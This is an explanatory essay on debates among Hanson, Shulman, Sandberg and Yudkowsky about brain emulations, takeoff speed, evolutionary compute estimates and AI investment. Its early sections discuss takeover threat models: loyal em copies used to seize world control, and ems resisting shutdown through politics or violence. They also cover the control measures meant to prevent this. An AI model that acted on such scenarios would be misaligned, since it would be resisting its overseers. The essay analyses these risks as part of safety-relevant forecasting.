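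He imagined millions of programmers in one of Google's server farms, all copied from a woman named Alice and expert in the same programming language. A new language comes along, and copies of Bob, who know it, offer to do the work for less. The Alices know that Google will soon evict them. They could accept this, or, with help from the many other ems who expect the same fate, they could use politics or violence to take enough capital to go on living.

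To Shulman, Hanson's peaceful economy with human investors looked unstable whether or not ems resisted eviction. If they resist, the people who own the capital are likely to lose it, because the ems have the numbers, the abilities and perhaps the weapons. If owners can make ems so obedient that whole lineages accept death, somebody can also use obedient ems to take over the world.

Hanson replied in a post, *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap*. He wrote that ordinary people in poor societies had accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of the unproductive elderly, and that most of those societies were not totalitarian. He listed several milder ways to prevent revolts. Owners could track an em's hardware and disable it remotely, bring in improved ems gradually, and keep copies in separate places if they would become obsolete at the same time. They could train each family of copies in several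 trades, so that the family would outlast any one trade. Other copies of the same em could own its hardware and evict it. Lenders might also have to promise retired ems a slow, cheap existence in virtual reality.

Shulman agreed that such methods could work, and said this was his point, because they were powerful means of control. Hanson answered that lenders already repossess cars and employers already check work histories without producing a world dictatorship. His reply weakens the dilemma, because an em that expects the police to enforce a contract doesn't have to be nearly as obedient as one that will fight for its owner. But Shulman's argument only required one capable project to have fanatically loyal ems.

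He had described such a project in the comments on *Emulations Go Foom*. A leading country develops ems in secret and scans only skilled, loyal people. It tests the copies exhaustively, some of them to destruction, and regularly replaces them with fresh copies from saved files so that their loyalties can't drift. Some copies take over military robots and watch the human population. Others, running thousands or millions of times faster than people, do research until the country can extend its control to the rest of the planet.

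Hanson thought that copies would quarrel, as twins do, and split into factions, as ideologues do. He also thought that a project seeking profit would choose whom to scan by their sanity and earning power, which wouldn't select for unusual loyalty. He told Shulman that his comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants" and compared him to Dr. Strangelove. Hanson expected firms and countries to adopt ems as they adopt any technology that lowers costs, whereas nuclear weapons are useful only in war.

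Shulman didn't believe an American or Chinese president who understood ems would leave them in private hands. Rulers usually have selfish reasons not to abuse groups they can trade with or tax. Those reasons disappear once people's labor is worth less than it costs to feed them. He expected most leaders to begin by disarming others, killing only as needed to stop them from developing the same technology. He himself preferred treaties backed by inspection. When he asked Hanson how likely it was that a secret state project with a six-month lead would succeed, Hanson gave no number and asked for Shulman's detailed model of how such a regime arises. Shulman said he had one but would need several posts to explain it.

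### Superorganisms

Two years later, Shulman (2010) gave part of that explanation in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. He used "superorganism" to mean a group of related ems whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and argued that competition would favor such groups.

The simplest advantage is that a superorganism can save an em when it is rested and interested, the state in which people do their best work, then start a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterward. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for jobs that take less than an hour or so. That gain happens only once, but gains from training accumulate. A superorganism can teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, build the next generation from the best and delete the rest. It can test changes to the emulated brain in the same way, though most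 would leave the em impaired or mentally ill. An em that wanted to live would resist being copied, altered and deleted in these ways.

Shulman gave some reasons why a person might accept being deleted and replaced by last night's copy. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is the continuity of a person's psychology. On that view, the replacement might be no worse than waking up with no memory of the evening before. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives a machine that destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Shulman noted that the survey did not ask about deleting one of two copies. Other people might want to survive but care more about a cause, as soldiers sometimes do.

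In a market where every em earns only its rent, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid other ems. Governments could forbid them, but in an economy that doubles every few weeks, a country that allowed them might soon outgrow the others. Superorganisms might also view losses in war differently. In Shulman's example, a first strike would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. That would be a disaster for ordinary people, but a superorganism could soon restore its numbers on new hardware, so the loss would resemble the routine deletion and replacement of copies.

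This would make it easier for one group to establish what Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a single world authority that no rival can challenge. Shulman warned that a ruler could staff the army, the police and the bureaucracy with copies of a few trusted ems and keep a bad regime in power forever. But he thought rival powers could use the same technique to enforce a treaty. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams. The inspectors could send only short, public messages and would return to their saved state afterward, so they could not take secrets home. He feared that without such an agreement, competition would push ems to alter their own minds in risky ways until little that people value was left. He proposed carefully selecting and testing the earliest ems so that any later singleton would start from humane values.

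Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs* that sharing values has drawbacks that grow with scale. A team is usually more united than a nation. Copies that adapt to different jobs also become different minds, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned. A superorganism that keeps replacing them with one standard em would have a worker that is decent at every task but worse than a specialist at each. Contracts, property and trade could deliver most of the gains Shulman described. For example, an em could agree before its creation to the terms on which its life would end. Hanson concluded that em organizations would be at most somewhat larger than human ones, and that there was no reason to expect them to encompass the world.

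AI companies now use something close to Shulman's scheme for a different purpose. Each session with a language model starts from the same saved model, and most sessions end without changing it. Hanson's objection about specialists is somewhat weaker now, since a single model can do many jobs. His doubts about loyalty have held up better, because Shulman imagined choosing a person whose character was already known, and the developers of a language model have no such person to start from.

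### Hardware or software as the last missing piece

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined a popular argument for expecting human-level AI before 2060. ("Singularity" here means roughly an intelligence explosion.) According to the argument, computers keep improving exponentially, so processing power greater than a human brain's will be cheap within a few decades, and researchers will probably write the software within about two decades after that.

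The middle step is the weak one, since having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to make it think. Sandberg summarized their conference talk in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), writing that a large part of it dealt with how much AI had improved because of better hardware. Better hardware had clearly helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, and it let researchers use larger datasets. In many fields, though, the link was weak, and better software often brought bigger improvements. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of computer scientists twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence.

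Sandberg suggested that progress depends on steps that must happen in sequence. Important insights are rare, and researchers can't design the next experiment until they have the result of the last. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't match a thousand people working for ten. This is a problem for Shulman's 2008 model, in which a researcher-year yields the same progress whether a thousand ems contribute it or a million do. Ems that think faster would shorten some of the steps, but not the wait for experiments that run at a fixed speed.

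Sandberg then compared what happens after the first human-level AI arrives. If hardware was the last thing needed, the first AI runs on the largest computer anyone can afford, something like a national supercomputer. Little capacity is left for copies, so at first the intelligence explosion can go only about as fast as hardware grows. If software was the last thing needed, computers have kept improving for years after becoming powerful enough to run such an AI, so whoever finds the program can run many copies, or very fast ones, almost immediately. This unused capacity is called a hardware overhang.

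An optimist about software should therefore expect AI to arrive early and take off fairly gently, while a pessimist should expect it to arrive late and take off suddenly. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth takeoff.

### The same program at two prices

Suppose researchers find a program equal to a good human scientist, and a project can spend a billion dollars a year running it. The project can run ten copies if each costs 100 million dollars a year, or a million copies if each costs 1,000 dollars. The program is the same in both cases, but in the second it is discovered later, when hardware is cheaper. If hardware costs halve every two years, the price of a copy takes about 33 years to fall from 100 million dollars to 1,000.

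| | 100 million dollars a copy | 1,000 dollars a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Copies for a billion dollars a year | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Copies two years later, same budget | 20 | 2,000,000 |
| Cost compared with a scientist paid 200,000 dollars | 500 times as much | one two-hundredth as much |

Ten extra scientists would hardly change the pace of research, even if they worked around the clock, but a million could outnumber all the people in the field on the first day. At the higher price, hardware progress alone would also take about 18 years to bring the program's cost down to the scientist's salary, and governments and workers could watch the price fall. At the lower price, the program would cost less than the scientist from the start.

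The warning could be shorter than 18 years, however. If better algorithms also halved the cost every year, it would fall to the scientist's salary in about six years. A gentle takeoff depends partly on software improving slowly after the first AI exists, but Shulman's 2008 model describes software improving quickly on fixed hardware. The two arguments are most compatible at the beginning, when there are too few copies of the AI to speed up the research.

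Miller had imagined an expensive first em in his 2008 post *Billion Dollar Bots*. A group with $300 million rents about $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand hours and produces an em that thinks at a tenth of human speed. The em has no commercial use, but everyone can see that cheaper hardware will eventually make ems useful, so people expect the transformation years before it comes. Miller did not find this reassuring, because he thought governments would spend trillions to win the race, and the American and Chinese militaries would each take huge risks to get there first, although both would prefer to slow down together. Hanson again denied that there had to be a race.

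If each copy of the software costs 100 million dollars, only states and the largest companies can take part, and none of them gets a large workforce. If a copy costs 1,000 dollars, a laboratory that keeps the software secret can acquire the equivalent of a large scientific community for the price of one research program. If the software leaks, thousands of groups can do the same, each on a scale limited by the computers it has. A software-limited takeoff could therefore be extremely concentrated or very widely shared, depending largely on secrecy and on who already owns the hardware.

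Sandberg considered the sudden takeoff more dangerous. After years of disappointing results, most societies would be unprepared, and there would be little time to make the AI docile. The advantage of moving first would tempt developers to neglect safety, a problem that Shulman and Armstrong (2011) pursued in work on development races. All the possible remedies were difficult. Researchers could try to solve the software problem sooner, while computers were still scarce, but if that were easy, someone would already have done it. Governments could prepare institutions or even slow the improvement of chips, but few would fund protection against something that looked unlikely. Sandberg also suggested speeding up brain emulation, in the hope that hardware would be the bottleneck there. He conceded that this might fail too, because if neuroscience were the last problem to be solved, there would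 already be plenty of spare computers when the first emulation was ready.

### How well the label "hardware-limited" fits

Shulman and Sandberg's evidence suggested that software was the bottleneck, but Sandberg kept the conclusion conditional and gave no probability for either case. Their joint work is therefore a poor basis for saying that Shulman saw hardware as the bottleneck.

The 2008 post supports the label in a narrower sense, because Shulman said there that hardware becomes the limiting resource once ems can do the research. That claim is about what limits growth after human-level AI exists, while the 2010 paper is about what delays human-level AI. A person can consistently believe that human-level AI requires an insight no one has had yet, and that after the insight the number of AI researchers will depend on the number of computers.

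Neural networks, already an old idea in 2010, later became far more capable when researchers trained them on much more data with much more computing power. Some of what looked like a shortage of insight between 1970 and 2010 may therefore have been a shortage of hardware, since researchers could not see how well a method would work until they had the hardware to run it at scale. Algorithms have also improved greatly, so the record does not show that hardware was the only obstacle.

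### Costly training and cheaper copies

Sandberg's comparison depends on the cost of running the first AI. Today, the largest single expense can come earlier, when a developer trains the model. Training uses many chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model takes far fewer, and the developer can reuse the training chips to run copies.

If a company trains a model on 100,000 chips for three months, and each chip can run ten copies at a useful speed, the company already owns enough hardware for a million copies when training ends. Hardware was a real limit, since the company could not have trained the model much earlier. Yet the company also has a hardware overhang, which in the 2010 argument appears only when software comes last.

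Today's AI therefore has features of both cases. As in the hardware-limited case, only a few organizations can afford the largest training runs, and outsiders can watch the spending rise. As in the software-limited case, a new ability can spread to a very large number of copies as soon as a model has it. But the sudden jump of the software-limited case has not happened so far, because models have improved in steps and people have used many copies of weaker systems before getting stronger ones.

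The overhang may also be smaller for difficult work. Some models reason at length before they answer, or work in large groups on one task, which takes far more computation than a quick reply. If each copy needed a thousand times as much computation to do research as well as a good scientist, the company in the example could run a thousand scientists instead of a million.

The newer debate is mostly about what such copies could do without more chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by the research group Forethought, starts from AI systems that can do all AI research themselves. Forethought points out that these systems could improve network designs, training methods and data on the hardware they already have, whereas skeptics often argue that they would have to wait for new chips. This is close to Shulman's 2008 equation with h held fixed, and whether it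 leads to an explosion again depends on how quickly the returns to research diminish.

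## Brains, evolution and how much compute is needed

Shulman and Sandberg left open how hard it would be to find the software for human-level AI. Shulman looked to biology for an upper limit on that difficulty. Evolution produced human intelligence by blind trial and error, so a search as large as evolution's is enough to find it, and engineers who know what they are looking for should need less. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom estimated the size of that search and asked how much can be inferred from evolution having succeeded once, on one planet. Shulman later added evidence about animal brains and the growth of AI spending. By 2023 he was arguing that people should put roughly half of their probability for human-level AI on the following ten years.

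### The size of evolution's search

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers had already cited human evolution as evidence that AI is feasible. Moravec compared AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom split the argument into two versions. In one, evolution's success suggests that the problem isn't extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by a different method. In the other, the only one that gives a figure for the compute required, programmers rerun evolution with genetic algorithms, which generate varied candidates, keep the best and vary them again.

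A program that evolves minds has to run each candidate's brain to find out how well it thinks, so Shulman and Bostrom based their estimate on the number of neurons. The world holds about 10¹⁹ insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. Allowing another factor of ten for all other animals gives 10²⁵. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. To replay a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer must run a billion times faster than real time. That requires 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second.

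Using cruder and finer models of the neuron widened the range to 10³¹–10⁴⁴. (The low end looks too low, because the crudest models save at most a factor of 1,000, which gives 10³⁴.) The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶. Computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, so another century of progress at that rate would only just get to the bottom of the range.

Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, however. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have already proved lethal countless times, and it works on immune systems and muscles as well as brains. Shulman told Patel that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, saves compute in two more ways. It calculates which small change to each connection in the network would reduce the error, and it keeps what the network has learned, whereas evolution discards each brain and passes on only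 the DNA. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether such savings came to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and they doubted that anyone could rerun evolution soon. Shulman still found the estimate useful as the top of a range in which the true requirement should lie.

### Planets where evolution failed

The argument assumes that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve. It could appear on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, and everyone able to ask the question would still live on one of those planets, so our existence may tell us nothing about the odds. If the odds were that low, a search as large as one planet's evolutionary history would be far too small to find intelligence again.

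Shulman and Bostrom examined this worry under two rival rules for reasoning about one's own existence. They illustrated the rules with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. Everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1 percent after tails, so heads is a hundred times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence that many people exist. That favors tails by a hundred to one before you see your room number, so the two effects cancel and heads and tails are equally likely.

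Under the self-indication assumption, the worry almost disappears. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers like us, so we should be nearly certain that it isn't extremely hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom noted that some people would object to learning so much about biology from so little evidence. The assumption also makes a person certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like them, if they gave that any chance to begin with.

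Under the self-sampling assumption, the intelligence of our own ancestors tells us little about how easily intelligence evolves, because we were bound to find it there however unlikely it was. Octopuses are better evidence because we weren't bound to find intelligence in them. Their last common ancestor with us was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and they evolved memory, tool use and visual communication separately. Crows branched off from our line about 300 million years ago and elephants about 100 million. Getting from a primitive nervous system to a clever animal therefore can't be extremely hard, unless that ancestor already had some rare feature on which all its descendants depend.

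The timing of evolution gives a second clue, which Hanson had worked out with an example about picking locks. Suppose people have an hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who open them all. They will have opened the hard locks at roughly even intervals, with about one more interval left at the end, no matter how hard each lock was. Earth can support life for perhaps 5.5 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain. Dividing the total by the time remaining suggests about five hard steps in the evolution of intelligence. With seven, only 21 percent of the planets that produce intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. Under the same model, it is very unlikely that more than one hard step fell within the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

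Evolution could still have involved one hard step. In slides that MIRI hosts, Shulman listed the remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, there is a hard step between animals such as chimpanzees and crows and ourselves, or the common ancestor happened to have a type of brain that was easy to extend. When he spoke to Patel, he was less worried about very early luck. If the rare event was the first cell or the first brain, he said, AI developers can skip it because they already exist and are choosing to build computers.

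### The human brain as a large primate brain

Whether a hard step separates humans from chimpanzees depends partly on how different their brains are. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension and counting the stained cell nuclei in small samples. Her 2009 paper, *The Human Brain in Numbers*, describes the human brain as a linearly scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as expected for its size. The usual estimate is 86 billion, but *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) argues that the evidence allows anything from 61 to 99 billion.

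Primates pack their neurons unusually tightly. Brain mass grows as the number of neurons to the power 1.6 in rodents and 1.1 in primates. A rodent lineage that acquired ten times as many neurons would need a brain 40 times as heavy, while a primate lineage would need one only 13 times as heavy.

This helps explain why animals with larger brains than ours are not cleverer. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel et al., 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human total. But 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement and may have grown to control the trunk. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles most planning and reasoning, weighs twice as much as ours but has only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with our 16 billion.

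Whales were a harder case because earlier studies credited the minke whale with 12.8 billion cortical neurons and the pilot whale with over 37 billion. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) applied the suspension method to half of one minke whale's brain and estimated 3.2 billion for the whole cortex. They think the older method sampled too little tissue. The result fits the pattern, but it comes from one animal and from researchers who had predicted low counts for whales. The pilot whale figure still needs the same check. A 2024 review, *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, gives 6 to 11 billion for large-brained animals such as whales and elephants and 12 to 16 billion for humans, so humans still lead, but by a smaller margin.

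Chimpanzees have six to seven billion cortical neurons, according to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*. Humans have about two and a half times as many, in a brain more than three times the size. Shulman told Patel that having a larger brain is like training a larger AI model, and that humans' much longer childhood is like training the model for longer. In his experience, AI skeptics kept naming abilities they said neural networks could never acquire, and larger networks kept acquiring them. One example was solving Winograd schemas, sentences that take common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to.

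Hanson moved some way toward the same view. In *Whence Better Brains?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that an article on the physics of brains had persuaded him that raw hardware mattered more in our history than he had thought. He guessed that humans needed only minor changes in brain organization. But he thought our main advantage over other primates was that we accumulate culture, which large brains and long lives made possible.

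### Why other animals gained less from larger brains

Shulman argues that more species haven't evolved bigger brains and longer learning periods because the drawbacks usually outweigh the benefits. If a small animal has a 50 percent chance of dying every three months and spends 30 months growing up and learning, it has to survive ten such periods, and only one in 1,024 will live to use what it has learned.

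Econlib (2005) describes a similar argument by the economist Arthur Robson. Hunter-gatherer parents invest so much in their children that they could never have recouped that investment if people had died as young as chimpanzees do. Longer lives and larger brains therefore had to evolve together.

Training for longer is much less of a burden for an AI developer, since doubling the length of a run roughly doubles the bill. DeepMind's Chinchilla study estimated how much data a language model of a given size should be trained on to make the best use of a compute budget. Shulman told Patel that, by that standard, a brain the size of ours should train for many millions of years. He concluded that animals are severely undertrained, although brains still learn more from each example than AI models do.

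Brains also take energy from the rest of the body. The human brain is 2 percent of our weight but uses 20 percent of the calories we burn at rest, and 65 percent in newborns, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. Among people today, brain size correlates only weakly with cognitive ability, at about 0.25. From this Shulman estimated that doubling the brain would raise ability by two standard deviations, or 30 IQ points, and raise the brain's share of the body's energy from 20 to 40 percent. For most of history, people who could save that energy were more likely to survive a famine or an infection.

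Intelligence is also more useful to an animal that can learn from others and act on what it learns. Whales are limited in how they can act because they have no hands. A monkey may discover how to open a clam with a rock, and its companions may copy it, but they don't teach the technique, so the group easily loses it. Small human populations can lose skills too. Shulman's example was Tasmania, where people forgot some of their fishing techniques. He thinks our ancestors reached the point where they gained techniques faster than they lost them. This made larger brains more valuable, and larger brains in turn helped people accumulate more techniques.

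### Yudkowsky's dinosaurs

Yudkowsky interprets the same history differently. In *New report*, the post introducing his 2013 paper on returns to intelligence, he wrote that most of the difference between modern humans and *Australopithecus*, a small-brained ancestor, probably came from improved software. In a 2021 online debate with Christiano and Cotra, he asked why dinosaurs had not become intelligent if more neurons were enough, since a large dinosaur would have spent a smaller share of its food on the extra brain tissue than an early human did. Elephants already have heads large enough for a human-sized cortex and would have needed only more connections inside them.

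Yudkowsky concluded that primates had inherited better algorithms, which made each additional neuron more useful, and that brains grew as a result. He compared the improved design to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and said it had to arise because evolution could not add much computing power. Once the design scaled well enough, human ancestors went from stone tools to moon landings in a very short time by evolutionary standards. If AI follows the same course, extra compute will bring limited gains until someone finds the right design, and general ability will then arrive abruptly. Yudkowsky acknowledged that intelligence would be less dangerous by default if human evolution had consisted of adding more of the same, with predictable gains.

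Christiano thought that the difference between chimpanzees and humans came mostly from brain size. He argued that chimpanzees are already exceptionally clever and that brain growth had been speeding up in primates and birds long before humans existed, so a sudden change in our own lineage would be an unlikely coincidence. He also extrapolated the relation between brain size and ability among people to a brain the size of a chimpanzee's and got an IQ of about 40, which seemed to him roughly the right size of gap. Yudkowsky called the comparison false because most people with an IQ of 40 have damaged brains, not small ones.

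Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples supported an important innovation somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, but not one between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his view did not require the later innovation in the same way, and said that 95 percent of what set our ancestors apart from dinosaurs should already have been present in the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. He still expected many smaller changes to the brain's algorithms after that. In the later discussion with Shulman, Cotra asked why the matching discovery in AI should still be to come, since it might have been the invention of neural networks or the method for training them. Her question considerably weakens the case for an abrupt arrival. If primates acquired a scalable design early and then spent tens of millions of years enlarging it, their history looks a lot like what AI companies have been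 doing.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that the prefrontal cortex, which handles planning and abstract thought, had grown twice as fast as the rest of the brain. But Herculano-Houzel's team had already found that it holds the same proportion of neurons in other primates as in people, according to Neuroscience News. That removes the most visible sign of a redesign, though the way the neurons are connected may still have changed.

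In a discussion with Yudkowsky, Shulman suggested that elephants never evolved a better cortex partly because intelligence is less useful to an animal without hands. Intelligence has a correlation of 0.6 or more with success in science and medicine, but only about 0.2 in simple manual work. For an animal without hands it might be 0.05 or 0.1, which would cut the reward for intelligence by a factor of four to ten. But an elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a person and, by the usual rule relating mass to energy use, burns about 16 times as much energy. That factor is larger than the drop in reward, so the low reward doesn't fully explain the elephant's cortex.

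He thought the tight packing of primate neurons might supply the rest. It made large numbers of neurons practical and shortened the distance signals had to travel, so a primate could also think faster than an elephant with the same number of neurons. This is the kind of change Yudkowsky was looking for, since it let primates gain more from growth than dinosaurs could. But it is an improvement in hardware and doesn't require a new way of thinking.

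Genes that affect brain size account for only a minority of the genetic differences in cognitive ability. The rest might come from harmful mutations, or from differences in curiosity, attention and the length of childhood, which Shulman compared to differences in an AI's training. He leaned toward this account but wrote that it was "not cleanly and conclusively shown". He told Yudkowsky that he had once had the same worry about evolution, and that the explanations he had found were still not fully satisfying without more detailed genetic data.

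### Spreading belief over the orders of magnitude

In the 2000s, Shulman expected human-level AI by about the middle of the century. He thought that if the algorithms proved extremely hard to discover, researchers could eventually copy them from the brain. He considered it very unlikely that human-level AI would need less compute than a fruit fly's brain uses in a minute, or more than it would take to repeat evolution's whole search after making the easy efficiency gains. Between those limits, he spread his probability fairly evenly across the orders of magnitude, giving 10²⁵ operations about the same chance as 10³⁰ or 10³⁵.

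The chance of success in a given year then depends on how much of the range developers cross in that year. Shulman told Patel that the compute in AI systems had grown by perhaps 24 orders of magnitude since 1952. A little more than half of that growth came before 2010, when researchers spent similar amounts on each experiment and bought faster computers over time. The rest took 13 years, because companies also began to spend far more. Developers were therefore crossing the range about four times as fast as before. Shulman thought the build-out would cover about half of the remaining distance in about a decade, so he put much of his probability on that period.

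Suppose, for illustration, that 15 orders of magnitude remained in 2023. Over the next ten years, training budgets grow a thousandfold, from $100 million to $100 billion, which covers three of them. Chips double in efficiency every two years, which adds one and a half, and algorithms double in efficiency every year, which adds three. Together these cover seven and a half orders of magnitude, half the range. Suppose also that each further order of magnitude takes 20 years, because budgets then grow only as fast as the economy and research slows down.

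| | Crossed during the year | Untried at the start of the year | Chance of success that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year of the build-out | 0.75 | 15 | 5% |
| Tenth year | 0.75 | 8.25 | 9% |
| First year after it ends | 0.05 | 7.5 | 0.7% |

The yearly chance of reaching human-level AI rises during the build-out, because each year without success rules out more of the possible compute requirements. After the build-out, it drops by more than a factor of ten. If human-level AI has not arrived by 2033, we should therefore expect it to take much longer.

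The result depends heavily on how many orders of magnitude of compute are assumed to remain. The build-out would cover a quarter of the distance if 30 remained and three quarters if ten did. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate of how much compute engineers could save compared with evolution was uncertain by 20 orders of magnitude, so biology alone can't establish a probability of one half. Shulman also relied on the rapid progress of language models, which made the nearer part of the range look more promising. He told Patel that human-level AI from a 100-billion-dollar effort would be on the early side, but he definitely would not rule it out.

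Shulman was more careful about extending any particular trend. Researchers had found that language models improved predictably as compute grew over eight or nine orders of magnitude. In 2021 he told Yudkowsky that this made him confident about the next couple of orders of magnitude, but not about ten more. The build-out in the example adds four and a half orders of magnitude from chips and spending alone.

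Cotra made a more formal forecast of this kind. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains, she estimated how much computation the brain does and then how much it would take to train a neural network to match it. Yudkowsky distrusted such methods because of Moravec's earlier forecast. In 1988 Moravec predicted that a 10-million-dollar supercomputer would match the brain's processing power before 2010, and that a 1,000-dollar personal computer would do so by 2030. In Christiano and colleagues' discussion, Yudkowsky said that Moravec had been right about the computers but wrong about AI, because nobody had the algorithms in 2010. Christiano thought Moravec's date for AI was 2030, not 2010, which would make Moravec one of the most accurate forecasters of his time. The method does better on that reading because it gives researchers some years of cheap computing in which to find the algorithms.

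### The build-out so far

Shulman expected companies to decide on each increase in spending by asking whether the last one had paid off. Google and Microsoft reportedly valued one percentage point of the search market at about a billion dollars, so he was sure they would pay for billion-dollar training runs. Wages worldwide total 50 to 70 trillion dollars a year, so an AI that could do all that work would justify almost any budget.

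Shulman was confident that existing chip factories could supply the build-out because of the size of the industry. In 2023 he put Nvidia's yearly revenue at 25 billion dollars and that of TSMC, which manufactures its chips, at over 50 billion. In 2021 less than 10 percent of TSMC's revenue came from Nvidia, and much of that was for video games. Chipmakers therefore had room to raise their output of AI chips more than tenfold. Nvidia later reported revenue of 130.5 billion dollars for the year to January 2025, and 57 billion for the quarter ending in October 2025.

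Spending on data centers has risen just as steeply. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Their plans for 2026 add up to as much as $740 billion (Fortune, October 2026, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*). At that rate, the total doubles about every 14 months. Some of the money goes to ordinary cloud services, but AI accounts for most of the increase.

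The cost of individual training runs is harder to follow because developers seldom publish it. Yudkowsky put the cost of GPT-3, from 2020, at $12 million, and GPT-4 cost perhaps $50 to $100 million. In a 2024 interview, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said models costing about $1 billion were already in training. That increase matches the six-month doubling time Shulman cited in 2023. At that rate, the largest run would cost about $18 billion by the end of 2026.

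OpenAI, at least, has probably fallen behind that trend. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) that the company took in 10 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of 10.9 billion. Its costs were therefore about 21 billion, including salaries, experiments and service to more than a billion users as well as training.

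Shulman said the industry could manage a 100-billion-dollar training run, and whether he was right depends on what the figure includes. If it means the price of the equipment, the four companies now spend that much every two months. The target is much further away if the figure means the value of the computing used in one run. Equipment that costs 100 billion dollars and lasts five years provides about 5 billion dollars' worth of computing in three months, so a company would need about two trillion dollars' worth of equipment to use 100 billion dollars' worth of computing in a three-month run.

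In 2021 Shulman also predicted that the use of AI chips would keep growing at enormous rates and that buyers would get more value from them than they paid. The growth has happened, but the profits are less certain. OpenAI is still losing money, and the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, as The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. Investors may keep paying for a while if they expect much larger revenues later, but even then spending can't double every 14 months for long. Seven more doublings, which would take just over eight years, would bring the four companies' yearly spending to nearly $95 trillion, close to the size of the world economy when Shulman made his forecast.

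## The 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky and its predictions

In September 2021 Shulman joined an online discussion in which Yudkowsky, Christiano and Cotra had been arguing about whether AI would transform the world gradually or suddenly. He contributed his evidence on animal brains and forecasts about the economy and the pace of technical progress. He and Yudkowsky then tried to work out what each would expect to see if the other were right. Events have since settled a few of their disagreements, and data OpenAI published in November 2026 are directly relevant to a test Shulman proposed.

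Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who took part, doubted that Yudkowsky and Christiano could find much to bet on. As he understood them, they agreed about nearly everything that would happen before the sudden change Yudkowsky expected in whatever drives AI's impact, and by then it would be too late to collect. Yudkowsky already had a bet of this kind with the economist Bryan Caplan, on whether the world would end before 2030, but had described it as something of a joke.

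### Which industries AI could enter

Shulman rejected the idea that regulation would block every large economic gain from AI. He went through the American national accounts industry by industry, looking for work that machines could legally take over.

| Industry | Size in Shulman's estimate | Why he thought AI could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | trillions of dollars | The law allows robotic factories, and firms can build them in friendly countries |
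| Finance | over a trillion | AI could help with sales and management |
| Restaurants, grocery stores and hotels | about a trillion | Machines could take orders and track stock |
| Software | almost half a trillion | Almost nobody regulates how firms write it |
| Driving | hundreds of billions | Regulators were keen on self-driving cars with humanlike accident rates |
| Warehouses and logistics | hundreds of billions | Regulation is light, and the robots mainly lacked good software |

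He thought that even in medicine and law, a licensed professional could pass on a machine's advice and serve many more people. He estimated that very large numbers of charismatic chatbots, doing work such as selling things and coaching manual workers, could more than double GDP "even with strong Baumol effects".

The economist William Baumol observed that when some kinds of work become far more productive, the remaining work takes up a growing share of the economy and limits total growth. In the simplest case, where people want all goods in fixed proportions, if AI takes over 30 percent of all work at almost no cost and the displaced workers move into the other 70 percent, output rises by a factor of 1/0.7, or 43 percent. To double output, AI would have to take over half of all work. Shulman's estimate therefore requires chatbots that can do a very large share of human work, directly or by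 making other workers more productive.

Yudkowsky objected that this way of reasoning left out human failure. He compared Shulman's survey to a recipe full of cheerful ingredients that omits how many teaspoons of disaster to add. His example was vaccines. In early 2020, someone listing the opportunities might have expected countries to build factories well ahead of American approval, sell the first doses to whoever would pay, and use the results to persuade other regulators. In Yudkowsky's view, countries did much less than that.

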